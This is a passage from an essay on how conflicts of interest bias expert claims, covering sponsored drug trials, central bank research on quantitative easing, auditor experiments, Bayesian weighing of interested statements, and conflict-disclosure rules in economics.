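Sloppy methods did not explain the gap. The sponsored studies were about as careful as the others on most points, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But their conclusions matched their results less often.

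John Ioannidis (2025), a Stanford professor of medicine who studies bias in research, told a conference that companies now know the checklists and spend the little extra it takes to satisfy them. He thinks much of the bias comes from the choice of question. Some trials are designed to show only that a drug is not worse than its rival by more than a chosen margin, so a slightly worse drug will pass if the margin is generous. In one year's largest trials of this type, the sponsor's drug succeeded 96.5 percent of the time. The robot federation's consultants also chose a question that could hardly have produced bad news.

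Part of the Cochrane gap may have an innocent explanation, which is that companies pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this by comparing trials that tested the same set of drugs but had different funders. For example, Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

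Across the available trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked about 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. Most of the difference came from publication, since companies' trials were more likely to be published if their drug had done well. The published literature could therefore be biased even if each trial was honest. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker rivals to test them against, so simple comparisons like those in the Cochrane review mix several effects.

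Some studies have found no link between funding and results, but their findings need careful interpretation. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* examined 67 trials of additives to infant formula and found no significant association. Yet 32 of the 40 industry trials (80 percent) had positive conclusions, compared with 7 of the 11 trials with other declared funding (64 percent). The ratio of these percentages, 1.26, is almost the same as Cochrane's ratio for results. With only 11 trials for comparison, the study was too small to distinguish an effect of that size from chance.

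In surgery, the evidence that industry sponsorship is associated with positive trial results is mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted eleven earlier studies, of which five found an association and six did not. Only two of the eleven had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association.

### Central banks on their own policy

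Since 2008 central banks have bought large quantities of bonds to lower long-term interest rates and revive their economies, a policy called quantitative easing. Their economists also publish research on whether it works. *Fifty shades of QE* (Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compares studies by central bankers with studies by academics, using 54 studies of the policy's effects in the United States, Britain and the euro area.

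The average study found that buying bonds worth 1 percent of a country's annual output raised output by 0.24 percent at the peak. Papers written entirely by central bankers put the effect about 0.15 percentage points higher than papers by academics, after adjustments for the country and the authors' experience. All of the central bank papers found a statistically significant effect on output, but only half of the academic ones did. The central bankers also described their findings in more positive language.

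Fabo and colleagues then followed the careers of 33 central bank authors. Those who had reported larger effects on output tended to rise further, by roughly half a rank for a typical difference in findings. Their banks might have rewarded them for welcome results, or loyal employees might both believe in the bank's policies and work harder. The gap between central bank and academic findings might also have a cause other than career incentives, since economists who believe in government intervention may prefer to work at central banks. Academics also have an incentive to report effects, because journals prefer papers that find them.

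Martin Weale and Tomasz Wieladek, who had both worked at the Bank of England, challenged the result in *Fifty Shades of QE Revisited* (2023). Ordinary regression gives extreme observations a lot of influence because it squares their distance from the line. With methods that reduce this influence, the gap of 0.15 points fell to 0.04 with one method and to zero with another, and neither estimate was statistically significant. The findings on tone and careers held up. Weale and Wieladek disclosed that the sample included papers they had written.

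In a second *Fifty Shades of QE*, Fabo, Jančoková and colleagues (2023) replied that the extreme estimates were not mistakes. The estimates came mostly from respected journals, and central bankers had cited them in speeches. All ten papers with the largest peak effects on output had at least one non-academic author. Weale and Wieladek wrote one of the top five.

The typical central bank paper seems to differ little from the typical academic one, but the highest estimates come almost entirely from papers with central bank authors. The bias across all 54 papers therefore seems modest at most, though it could be much larger among the estimates that officials quote. Two of the four researchers who reported the gap worked at central banks, so their finding went partly against their own interests.

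### Auditors and film critics

In the first of three experiments, Moore and colleagues gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting problems. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those working for the investor.

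The conflict of interest in this experiment was weak, since the client was imaginary and there was no fee. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed was headed "Auditor independence and bias". Real auditors, who depend on real clients, may be more biased, but they also face lawsuits and regulators, which the experiment left out.

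Moore and colleagues had found that buyers' and sellers' agents on commission were no more biased than those on a flat fee, so they ran another experiment in which every agent got a flat fee. Some agents never met their clients, while others spent a few minutes getting to know them. Asked for an impartial valuation, sellers' agents still put the company at $16.5 million on average and buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Those who had never met their clients seemed somewhat less biased, though the difference could have been due to chance. More than half of the agents bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only a quarter were.

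In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals, who often do not notice how far it has gone. If they are right, a speaker's sincere denial of bias is weak evidence that the speaker is unbiased.

Film reviewers did not appear to favor studios that shared an owner with their outlet. News Corp.'s newspapers rated films from 20th Century Fox, its sister studio, higher than other films, and Good Authority reported that such reviewers were described as "mildly biased" in an early version of the research. But the difference disappeared once DellaVigna and Hermle matched reviewers by taste, and they could rule out a bias as small as one extra star in every thirteen films. They also found no sign that the outlets avoided reviewing their sister studios' bad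 films.

### Too small to explain the largest errors

The controlled studies that find a bias mostly find a moderate one. Sponsored drug studies are about 25% more likely to report good results, and a sponsored drug looks about 50% more effective. These numbers give a sense of scale, but applying them to technology forecasts is risky, because Ioannidis and his colleagues found that biases in one science often do not appear in another.

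Suppose a consultancy expects machines to threaten 20 percent of jobs but, because of its interests, publishes an estimate of 30 percent. Independent estimates for the United States ranged from 9 to 47 percent, so nobody could detect the bias by comparing the consultancy's estimate with the others. A 50 percent exaggeration is also too small to explain the largest errors. The rule that internet traffic doubled every 100 days was wrong by a factor of more than 200 after three years, and few of the banks' economists or their critics expected anything like the collapse of 2008. Mistakes like these were probably mostly due to ordinary error. Incentives had more to do with how long the mistakes lasted, because people who could have corrected them had reasons to keep quiet.

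Incentives also seem to affect wording more reliably than numbers. The central bankers' positive tone held up when the gap in their estimates did not. David Lereah's "positive spin" on housing and the warning that Portes and Baldursson left out of their summary fit this pattern. A reader who checks only the figures can miss much of the bias.

### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The same analyst can be biased on one question and accurate on another. Lin and McNichols found that underwriters' analysts were generally no more optimistic than other analysts about a company's earnings for the current and following year, but they were more optimistic about its long-term growth and more likely to recommend the shares. A bad earnings forecast soon becomes obvious when the company announces its results, but nobody can say exactly when a "buy" recommendation has failed.

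Analysts whose banks lend to a company show the pattern more clearly. *Banking Relationships and Sell-Side Research* (Ergungor, Madureira and colleagues, 2011) found that these analysts' earnings forecasts became more accurate than other analysts' after the loan began, presumably because the bank had learned more about the company. Their recommendations and long-term growth forecasts were still too optimistic. An expert with a stake in the outcome can therefore be more accurate than others on one question and still too optimistic on another. The optimism predated the loan, so lending cannot have been its only cause.

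A ten-year employment forecast answers a vague question, and feedback on it comes late. "Significant job losses" can mean almost anything, and the forecaster may have changed jobs by the time the figures arrive. Film reviews are just as subjective, but DellaVigna and Hermle found no bias in them, so vagueness alone is not enough to produce it. They offer three possible reasons for the lack of bias: outlets value their reputations, conglomerates may not be set up to pressure critics, and a kind review earns the studio little.

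The size of the payoff also matters in other fields. Oostrom found a larger sponsorship effect for drugs with larger markets, much as Standard & Poor's ratings had risen for companies likely to pay large fees. The risk of bias is greater when one client provides much of the income. A critic who offends one studio can still review hundreds of other films, but a rating agency that offended one of the few banks behind most mortgage securities could lose a large share of its business.

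An employer can have similar power without paying for any particular answer. Fabo and colleagues surveyed the heads of research at 24 central banks and found that managers at nine of them reviewed every research paper before release. These reviews may just improve the papers. But the German central bank's leaders publicly opposed bond-buying, and its researchers reported smaller effects on output than academics did, while researchers at other central banks reported larger ones. Only two German papers covered output, so this is suggestive at best. The pattern fits what IMF staff said about their careers and what Hong and Kubik found about promotions for optimistic analysts.

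Reputation restrains bias only if the audience finds out about mistakes soon enough to punish the people who made them. Rating agencies had built reputations over more than half a century and still gave top ratings to securities that failed, because for years nobody could tell a good rating from a bad one. Economists on leave at AI companies also have reputations to lose, but people may not be able to judge their forecasts until after the economists have returned to their universities.

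### The trouble with famous failures

Several of the seven cases are well known because something went wrong, which makes them a poor sample for judging how often incentives mislead the public. Suppose people make 1,000 reassuring statements about new technologies, 800 of them by interested speakers, and that interested and disinterested speakers are both wrong 15 percent of the time. Interested speakers will then account for 120 of the 150 failures, or 80 percent, although their interests made no difference. If those interests raised their error rate to 20 percent, their share would rise only to 84 percent, so a historian who studied only failures could hardly tell the two situations apart.

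Journalists and investigators also look harder for payments after a disaster. Few people asked who had paid for reports on banks that survived. Conlow reports that Uber paid academic economists hundreds of thousands of dollars for research that supported its lobbying, and that economists with ties to the beef-packing industry contributed to a government study of it. Both are fair examples of conflicts of interest, but Conlow chose them to show a problem, so they cannot show how common it is.

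Choosing cases by outcome can also hide bias, because nobody investigates a slanted forecast that turned out right by luck. People tend to forget failed alarms unless they are funny, like Clifford Stoll's essay. A collection of famous failed reassurances therefore makes reassurance look more dangerous than alarm, even if both fail equally often.

Including cases that ended well, or that have not ended, only slightly reduces the selection bias. The manufacturers of 1955 are included because people still argue about automation, and the AI companies because people are worried about AI now.

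Studies of bias can be biased too. Researchers are more likely to look for bias where they suspect it, and a study that finds it may be easier to publish. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that the results favored the sponsor in 92 percent of trials funded only by industry and 80 percent of those with mixed funding. But doctors cite successful drugs more often than failures, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general.

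To avoid choosing cases by how they turned out, the best studies collect every case of a certain kind. Michaely and Womack took all the companies they had data for that went public in a two-year period, and Oostrom took all the available trials of two classes of drugs, including unpublished ones. To do the same for technology, researchers would have to collect every prominent forecast made in a given year, including those since forgotten, record who had a stake in each, and wait to see which came true.

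## How much weight to give an interested statement

Someone who reads a reassurance in the news seldom has thousands of comparable statements to check it against. But anyone can ask how likely the speaker would be to say the same thing if it were false. The likelihood ratio, the probability of the statement if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, turns that question into a number. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief after new evidence,

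odds after the statement = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A reader who is 60 percent confident that a technology is safe starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

Suppose a reader thinks a technology has a 60 percent chance of being safe, which is odds of 1.5. An independent expert who has studied it would call it safe 80 percent of the time if it is safe and 20 percent of the time if it is not, because experts make mistakes. The ratio of those two rates is 4, so the expert's reassurance raises the odds to 6, or about 86 percent. The manufacturer's own expert would call it safe 95 percent of the time if it is safe and 70 percent of the time if it is not. That ratio is only about 1.36, so the same reassurance raises the reader's belief to about 67 percent.

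| What the reader hears | Chance of hearing it if the technology is safe | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief that it is safe, starting from 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent expert reassures | 80% | 20% | 4 | 86% |
| Interested expert reassures | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 67% |
| Independent expert warns | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 27% |
| Interested expert warns | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 20% |

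The manufacturer's expert is less convincing because they would offer reassurance 70 percent of the time even if it were false. If that figure were 95 percent, the same as when the reassurance is true, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the reader's estimate should stay at 60 percent.

A warning from the manufacturer's expert shifts the reader's view more than one from the independent expert because it is less likely to be a false alarm. The independent expert wrongly condemns one safe technology in five. The manufacturer's expert has a strong reason to double-check before criticizing a technology, and wrongly condemns only one safe technology in twenty. The manufacturer's expert also fails to warn about most dangerous technologies, but that doesn't matter much once a warning has been given.

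In a talk on bias in medicine, Ioannidis described his team's review of 185 papers that pooled the results of antidepressant trials. Only 31 percent had anything negative about the drugs in their summaries. Papers with an author who worked for the drug's manufacturer were 22 times less likely than the others to include a negative statement. Only one of them did, and he said its author no longer works with the industry. A doctor learns almost nothing from praise in such papers but should pay attention to the one criticism.

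Voters seem to reason in a similar way. Knight and Chiang's *Media Bias and Influence* (2008) found that newspaper endorsements won votes for American presidential candidates. But a left-leaning paper's endorsement of a Democrat had less influence than one from a neutral or right-leaning paper.

A warning from the head of an AI company is not clearly a statement against interest, since it may impress investors. Suppose such a person would warn 40 percent of the time if the technology were safe and 60 percent of the time if it were not. A reader who thought the technology 60 percent likely to be safe should then lower that estimate only to 50 percent after hearing the warning. A statement that does go against the speaker's interest can still be wrong. John Snyder, for example, sold automatic equipment and overstated the number of jobs lost to it.

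The percentages are guesses, though a speaker's record can limit them. Sponsors' drugs, for example, succeeded in 96.5 percent of the trials. If a fifth of those drugs were really inferior, at least 82 percent of the inferior ones must have passed, and a success has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.2. If only one in twenty was inferior, the ratio could be as high as 3.3. The limit therefore depends on the share of drugs assumed to be inferior, which the record alone cannot settle.

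### Withheld studies and shared paymasters

A sponsor can weaken good evidence by choosing which of it to publish. Suppose a company commissions three studies from independent experts, each as reliable as the one above, and publishes a reassuring one if it gets any. If the technology is safe, the chance that at least one study is reassuring is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

If it is not safe, the chance is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488

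The ratio is about 2, so the reader's belief should rise to 75 percent. If the company had commissioned only the published study, the ratio would be about 4 and the reader's belief should rise to 86 percent. If it had commissioned ten studies, the ratio would be about 1.1 and the reader's belief should hardly change.

Knowing how many studies there were helps a great deal. Suppose the reader knows that the company commissioned three and would have published every reassuring one, but only one has appeared. The other two must have been warnings, so the combined likelihood ratio is 4 × ¼ × ¼, or ¼. The reader's belief should fall to 27 percent, even though the published study alone would have raised it. Landsbanki's lenders could not make this calculation in the summer of 2008 because they did not know that Buiter and Sibert's paper existed.

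In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) describes a clever arguer hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. In a comment, Yudkowsky explained that a listener should become more confident that the diamond is there with each good point, then much less confident when the arguer stops, because the listener knows there were no more points to make. Another commenter added that a weak opening should also lower the listener's confidence, since people usually put their best arguments first. Likewise, if a company that holds all the data on its product offers one customer survey as proof that the product is harmless, readers should wonder why it has nothing better.

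Counting each speaker as separate evidence is a similar mistake. Suppose ten of the manufacturer's experts call the technology safe. If each decided independently what to say, the ten ratios of 1.36 would multiply to about 21, and the reader's belief would rise to 97 percent. But if the company decides what to say and all ten repeat it, hearing all ten is as likely as hearing one, and the ratio is still 1.36. Most employers are somewhere in between. If there is a 90 percent chance that the company decides for everyone and a 10 percent chance that each expert decides alone, the ten together have a ratio of about 1.45, which raises the reader's belief to 68 percent, one point more than a single expert would.

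The philosopher Alvin Goldman made a similar point in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) with the example of a guru whose followers slavishly believe whatever the guru believes. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that opinions which depend on one another can sometimes add evidence. He could be right about the ten experts. If some of them would resign rather than repeat a falsehood, their staying is weak evidence that what they say is true.

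Speakers can also share a source without sharing an employer, like the two government agencies that got their figure for internet traffic from WorldCom.

### Correcting a forecast by past errors

When a source has published many forecasts, readers can rely on its record instead of guessing at probabilities. Write each past error as the forecast minus the outcome. Then

corrected forecast = new forecast − average past error

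Suppose an industry group has made five forecasts of job losses, and the actual losses were higher by 1, 5, 2, 4 and 3 percentage points. The forecasts were too low by an average of 3 points, so a new forecast of 4 percent becomes 7 percent. The reader does not need to separate the error caused by incentives from ordinary error, because the average includes both. But the correction will mislead if the cause of the error has gone away, for example if the group has since replaced its forecasters.

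One or two bad forecasts could easily be bad luck. Statisticians deal with this by giving a source's own record only part of the weight and filling in the rest from similar sources:

estimated error = *w* × own average error + (1 − *w*) × average error of similar sources

*w* = *n* ÷ (*n* + *k*)

Here *n* is the number of past forecasts, and *k* is the variance of the luck in each forecast divided by the variance of the bias between sources. If luck typically moves a forecast by 3 points and the biases of different sources typically differ by 1.5, then *k* is 9 ÷ 2.25, or 4. If a source's only past forecast was 10 points too low, in a field where forecasts are on average 2 points too low, its own record gets a weight of one fifth, and the reader should add 3.6 points to its next forecast. After sixteen forecasts with the same average error, the reader should add 8.4.

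Forecasts about the same event are weaker evidence than their number suggests. A trade association that made five optimistic forecasts of house prices between 2004 and 2006 missed the same crash each time, so the five forecasts count as one error.

Forecasts about AI and jobs have almost no track record, because most are not yet due. Readers can't sensibly shift a forecast up or down without knowing which way its source usually errs, so they should treat it as less certain instead. Independent researchers' findings need correcting too. Ioannidis estimates that the effects economists publish are on average about four times too large, a problem he connects with small studies.

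### How much trust a conflict costs

Barrios and colleagues measured how much people discount research when they learn its author has a conflict of interest. In autumn 2023 they surveyed 1,246 academic economists and 1,280 members of the American public. Respondents read nine short descriptions of findings, nearly all from papers in reputable journals, and rated how much they believed each one. They then learned something about the people behind the research, such as an author's consulting fee from a company with a stake in the result, and said how this changed their trust.

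Trust fell by 28 percent on average, a figure that depends on how Barrios and colleagues turned words into numbers. They counted "somewhat undermines my trust" as a 20 percent fall and "seriously undermines" as 50 percent. These values were cautious compared with the 50 and 75 percent that GPT-4 Omni, an AI model, gave when they asked it to convert the same phrases.

The size of the payment mattered relatively little. A consulting fee of $10,000 reduced readers' trust in the author by 37 percent, and a fee of $1 million reduced it by 44 percent. Control over data mattered more. Trust fell by 52 percent when a company that supplied the data could review the paper before publication, and rose by 12 percent when the company had given up that right. Respondents also gave more credit to findings that went against the interests of the company involved. When a ride-sharing company supplied the data,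 trust fell by 27 percent if the finding favored the industry but by only 13 percent if it did not.

Barrios and colleagues argue that the 28 percent understates how much less a conflicted paper is worth, because readers already suspect that some papers are conflicted before anyone tells them. Set a reader's initial trust at 100. After the disclosure it is 72. But the initial 100 was an average over all papers the reader might have been looking at, and Barrios and colleagues estimate that 39 percent of them have a conflict. If those are worth 72 each, the other 61 percent must be worth about 118 for the average to be 100. A conflicted paper is therefore worth 72 ÷ 118, or 61 percent, of an unconflicted one. In general,

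discount = *r* ÷ (1 − λ(1 − *r*))

where *r* is the fall in trust and λ is the share of papers that readers expect to be conflicted. With *r* at 0.28 and λ at 0.39, the discount is 39 percent.

They took λ from 551 papers published in the American Economic Review, a leading journal, between 2019 and 2023, and assumed that readers expected the same share. The discount is sensitive to this choice. The share was 29 percent in another journal they checked, which would give a discount of 35 percent. Chicago Booth's *Scholars’ Conflicts of Interest Matter*, a summary of the research, gives a share of 65 percent under a broad definition of conflict, which would raise the discount to 53 percent.

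Stucke and Bentley criticized this part of the method in ProMarket, pointing to a test in which Barrios and colleagues set λ at 60 percent because that share of studies of central banks' bond-buying had central bank authors. Some of those authors may have believed in the policy before the bank hired them. Stucke and Bentley also argue that a discount on conflicted papers misses later papers that build on them, whose authors may have no conflict and not know where the bias began. For comparison, they note that more than 400 American court decisions have cited the consumer welfare standard in antitrust law, but only 16 named the Robert Bork book from which the Supreme Court had taken it.

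Magali Eben, a competition lawyer at the University of Glasgow, told Shi, ProMarket's managing editor, that there is no solid measure of how much to discount research for each kind of funding. ProMarket published these objections even though it belongs to a research center directed by Luigi Zingales, who co-wrote the study. Zingales has argued since 2013 that business interests can capture economists, and the new study's conclusions fit that view. In the study's own survey, readers trusted a finding 12 percent less when it was in line with the author's earlier work.

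The 39 percent is also hard to interpret. Barrios and colleagues define a paper's value as the reader's belief after reading it divided by the belief before. In the earlier example, an independent expert raised the reader's belief from 60 to 86 percent. Ignoring the expert would leave it at 60, which is only 30 percent less than 86. A reader who cut the 86 percent by 39 percent would end at 52 percent, and so would trust the technology less after a reassurance than before it. The study is good evidence that people discount conflicted research heavily, but its 39 percent is not a suitable multiplier for a reader's own beliefs.

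The model Barrios and colleagues built is more useful than their headline number. For the bond-buying studies, they assumed that a fair study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 percent chance of reporting one that does not exist, a likelihood ratio of 16. They also assumed that a conflict turns half of all negative results into positive ones, which raises those chances to 90 and 52.5 percent and lowers the ratio to 1.7. Even so, learning of the conflict would reduce a rational reader's trust by only about 16 percent, partly because the reader would already expect most authors in the field to have one.

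### A procedure for checking a reassurance

When experts disagree, Goldman lists five things a layperson can go on: the experts' arguments, their interests, their past records, how many other experts agree with them, and what other experts think of their competence. Interests are only one of the five, and it is better not to start with them, because a reader who already suspects a speaker will look harder for faults in the argument.

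1. Write down the exact claim, including its date and any number, and how likely it seemed before the speaker made it.
2. Check whatever does not require trusting the speaker, such as public data and the logic of the argument.
3. Work out what the speaker gains if this audience believes this claim, including jobs the speaker may want later.
4. Ask what is missing, such as unpublished studies or people who cannot speak freely, and count speakers with one paymaster as little more than one.
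5. Look for evidence from independent speakers, from before and after the speaker's stake changed, from private statements, and from conduct.
6. Estimate how often the speaker would say this if it were true and if it were false, and revise the odds. For a number, correct by past errors if there are enough of them.
7. Do the same for someone with the opposite stake who makes the opposite claim.

In July 2026, for example, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, forecast that AI would not make unemployment noticeably higher within a year. If "noticeably" means at least half a percentage point, a reader might have given the claim an 85 percent chance before hearing it from him, because new technologies usually take years to affect total employment.

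His measure of unemployment among exposed workers leaves out graduates who have never had a job. This weakens his account of the present more than his forecast, because total unemployment includes graduates who are looking for work.

A calm forecast suited a company about to sell shares, though it also contradicted the company's chief executive. Outsiders do not know what the company's economists have chosen not to publish, and no private statement has come to light. However, the independent Stanford brief also found little effect on total employment so far.

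Suppose McCrory would have published this forecast 80 percent of the time if it were true and 50 percent if it were false. The ratio of 1.6 raises a reader's belief from 85 to 90 percent. An independent economist with the same data might publish a false forecast 40 percent of the time, since honest forecasters often miss a rise in unemployment a year ahead, and the reader's belief would then rise to 92 percent. Under these assumptions, McCrory's employer makes a difference of two points, and the difficulty of forecasting matters much more. Readers should discount McCrory's forecast because of who paid for it as much as they would discount a union economist's forecast of rising unemployment.

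### Discounting too much

Ignoring everyone with a stake saves effort but can lead to large mistakes. In the first example, a reader who ignored the manufacturer's reassurance would make only a small mistake, staying at 60 percent instead of moving to 67, but one who ignored its warning would stay at 60 percent instead of falling to 20.

The shortcut also discards information. Suppose an insider with good data would call a technology safe 98 percent of the time if it is safe and 30 percent of the time if it is not, while an outsider with poor data would do so 60 and 40 percent of the time. The insider's reassurance is then about 3.3 times as likely if the technology is safe as if it is not, compared with 1.5 times for the outsider's. A reader should therefore give the insider's reassurance more weight, even though the insider is more biased.

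A reassurance should make people more worried only if the speaker is more likely to offer it when something is wrong. For example, a sound bank rarely needs to announce that it is sound, so a sudden announcement may be a bad sign, as it was when Landsbanki claimed in August 2008 to have enough cash for a year. But that inference depends on how banks usually behave, not just on the speaker having a stake in the answer.

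Motive is also a poor reason to reject an argument that readers can check. In *The Bottom Line*, an earlier essay, Yudkowsky wrote that a hired arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. But the facts the arguer cites are still evidence. Yudkowsky also warned readers to apply the point to their own thinking instead of using it against every conclusion they dislike. Giorgio Monti, a law professor at Tilburg University, told Shi that leaving out research because someone funded it "is not smart", and that a paper that only repeats its sponsor's line should fail on quality anyway.

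Goldman suggests that readers who cannot follow the technical evidence watch whether one side of a debate keeps answering the other's points while the other cannot reply. He warns that quick, polished answers are a less reliable sign, because people can be coached to give them.

People are most likely to skip these checks for their own side. Barrios and colleagues told economists that a paper on a trading strategy was by someone who had received $1 million in consulting fees. Trust fell by 36 percent among specialists in industrial organization, the study of markets and competition, but by only 15 percent among financial economists. When the conflict instead involved an expert witness for a supermarket chain, trust fell by 39 percent among financial economists and 23 percent among industrial organization specialists. Monti suggested, more charitably, that specialists may know the author's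 record or trust the journal's referees. Eben said she is more suspicious in her own field, where she is more likely to know about undeclared funding.

The same economists also judged their own disclosures more favorably than their colleagues'. Ninety-five percent answered "yes" or "mostly" when asked whether they had adequately disclosed their own conflicts of interest, but only 45 percent gave either answer about economists in general.

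## Rules and practices that reduce the bias

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but economics journals adopted it later than medical journals did. By 2006, about 90 percent of leading medical journals had disclosure policies for authors. Barrios and colleagues report that the Review of Financial Studies became the first major economics journal to adopt one that year. The American Economic Review followed in 2012.

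The financial crisis prompted the American Economic Association to act on economists' undisclosed financial ties. Kwak's *Disclosure Rules for Economists* reprints a letter in which Epstein and Carrick-Hagenbarth urged the association to adopt a code of ethics. The letter cited a Reuters study of 82 academics who had testified to Congress during the debate over financial reform, about a third of whom had not mentioned their financial ties. Fortune (2012) reported that the association acted partly in response to such criticism, which the documentary *Inside Job* had also made.

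The American Economic Association (2012) requires authors to say who paid for a study and to name any interested party that has given them $10,000 or more in the past three years. Access to data counts as support. Authors must also list relevant board seats, report the same ties for close relatives and partners, and say whether anyone had the right to review the paper before it circulated. If an author hides a conflict, the association's *Disclosure Policy* allows a journal to reverse its acceptance of the paper or post a note about the violation.

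These rules bind only authors in the association's own journals. The association only "urges" economists to follow them in opinion articles, broadcasts and testimony, where most reassurance reaches the public. Even journal readers may miss a disclosure. Conlow points out in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking* that the association's journals keep disclosures in a separate file that readers have to download. Conlow also describes a paper on the benefits of Uber whose first page says only that at least one author had a relevant financial relationship. Readers had to follow a link and open a drop-down menu to learn that two authors had worked for Uber.

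Disclosures are easier to check in medicine than in economics, because American drug companies must report their payments to doctors in a public database and economics has nothing similar. Even so, *Behind the Paywall* (2025) found substantial undisclosed payments to authors in two leading psychiatry journals. The ten highest-earning authors accounted for 85 percent of the undisclosed money at one journal and nearly all of it at the other, so editors could have caught most of it by checking a few authors.

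### When a warning makes advice worse

Disclosure can fail even when everyone obeys the rules. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had students guess the value of the coins in six jars. The guessers saw each jar for ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisers examined it closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and suggested a value. Guessers always earned more for accuracy. Some advisers did too, while others earned more when the guess was too high. Only some of the guessers with conflicted advisers saw a note explaining how the adviser was paid.

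The table gives the results from Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The jars held $18.16 on average.

| | Adviser gains from accuracy | Adviser gains from high guesses, hidden | Adviser gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

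Advisers exaggerated by about $4 more when the guessers knew about the conflict. The guessers discounted the advice more, but not enough. The average guess in the last column is almost exactly right only because people tend to underestimate the value of coins in a jar, which happened to offset the exaggeration. Individual guesses were further off than in the other groups.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided that problem by using recent house sales in Pittsburgh, whose prices people could estimate fairly well. Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,000 when the conflict was hidden and $255,000 when they had to disclose it.

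*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) gives two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest may make advice more biased. Advisers who expect the audience to discount their advice may exaggerate to compensate. They may also feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, and participants in a follow-up study did judge biased advice less unethical if a disclosure came first.

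Disclosure can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. In another experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, advisers won a prize only if the other person chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse one, 52 percent of people took it if the conflict was hidden and 81 percent if the adviser had disclosed it. People who knew of the conflict trusted the advice less but did not want to seem to accuse the adviser of corruption. The effect shrank when the disclosure came privately from an outside source, or when people could choose alone. Newspaper readers are probably under less pressure than a patient in a doctor's office, and a journalist's note about funding should work better than a speaker's own disclosure.

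Reputation sometimes restrains advisers better when clients don't know about their conflicts of interest. In Deck and Tracy's *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, clients gave advisers star ratings that later clients could see. Advisers showed no systematic bias when their conflict was hidden, but they were biased when clients knew about it.

The best evidence for disclosure comes from experiments in which advisers could refuse a conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, let advisers choose between a payment for accuracy and one that rewarded high estimates. When the choice would stay secret, 63 percent took the conflicted payment, but only 33 percent did when they would have to disclose it. The people they advised were also right more often with disclosure, 35 percent of the time against 14 percent. Disclosure rules may therefore help mostly by leading economists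 to turn down fees that would look bad in print.

Other experiments also support disclosure, but Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that these experiments make it unrealistically clear when an adviser is lying. Most biased professionals believe their own advice, so their audience has no lie to detect.

Loewenstein and colleagues report that people gave conflicted advice less weight when they received unconflicted advice at the same time, but only if they knew which was which and the conflicted advice was clearly biased. A journalist can meet all but the last condition by quoting a company's economist and an independent one in the same article and identifying each. The Global Settlement of 2003 similarly required banks to buy independent research for their customers.

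### Control over publication

A sponsor that can block or edit a study has more power over it than one that only pays for it. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, trust in a paper rose 12 percent when a company gave up its right to review it, and economists accounted for the rise. Trust rose 23 percent among ordinary economists and 19 percent among leading ones. It rose only 3 percent among the public, which could be due to chance. Economists may know better what a right to review allows. But the survey measured trust, and a waiver could raise trust without making the research less biased.

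The American Economic Association's journals accept papers that a data provider has reviewed, as long as the author discloses the review. The association's *Disclosure Examples* requires this even if the review's only purpose is to protect confidential information. Barrios and colleagues want journals to refuse papers that the provider can review for any reason other than confidentiality, and to publish the terms of data agreements, possibly excluding payments. A company that wants the prestige of a journal article would then have to give up its veto, so researchers could more easily refuse one.

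A company can give up its right to review a study and still influence the result by choosing the data. Barrios and colleagues quote leaked messages from Uber about an academic who had finished a commissioned study and wanted data for an independent, unpaid one. Some executives feared losing "editorial control", but a senior colleague saw little risk because "we also decide what data we share with him." A useful contract would therefore specify, before the work begins, which data the researcher will receive, and would give the researcher the final say on publication.

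Researchers also have to want to publish. Buiter and Sibert agreed to keep their warning about Iceland's banks confidential. An economist who hopes to get another dataset next year may soften a paper even if nobody has asked to see it. Employees are in an even weaker position because their employer usually owns their work.

### Registering a study in advance

Registration makes it harder to hide a study or change its method after seeing the result. Before collecting or analyzing the data, researchers file a dated public plan that states the question, the data and the main measure of success. Anyone can later count the registered studies that were never published and check whether the published ones followed their plans.

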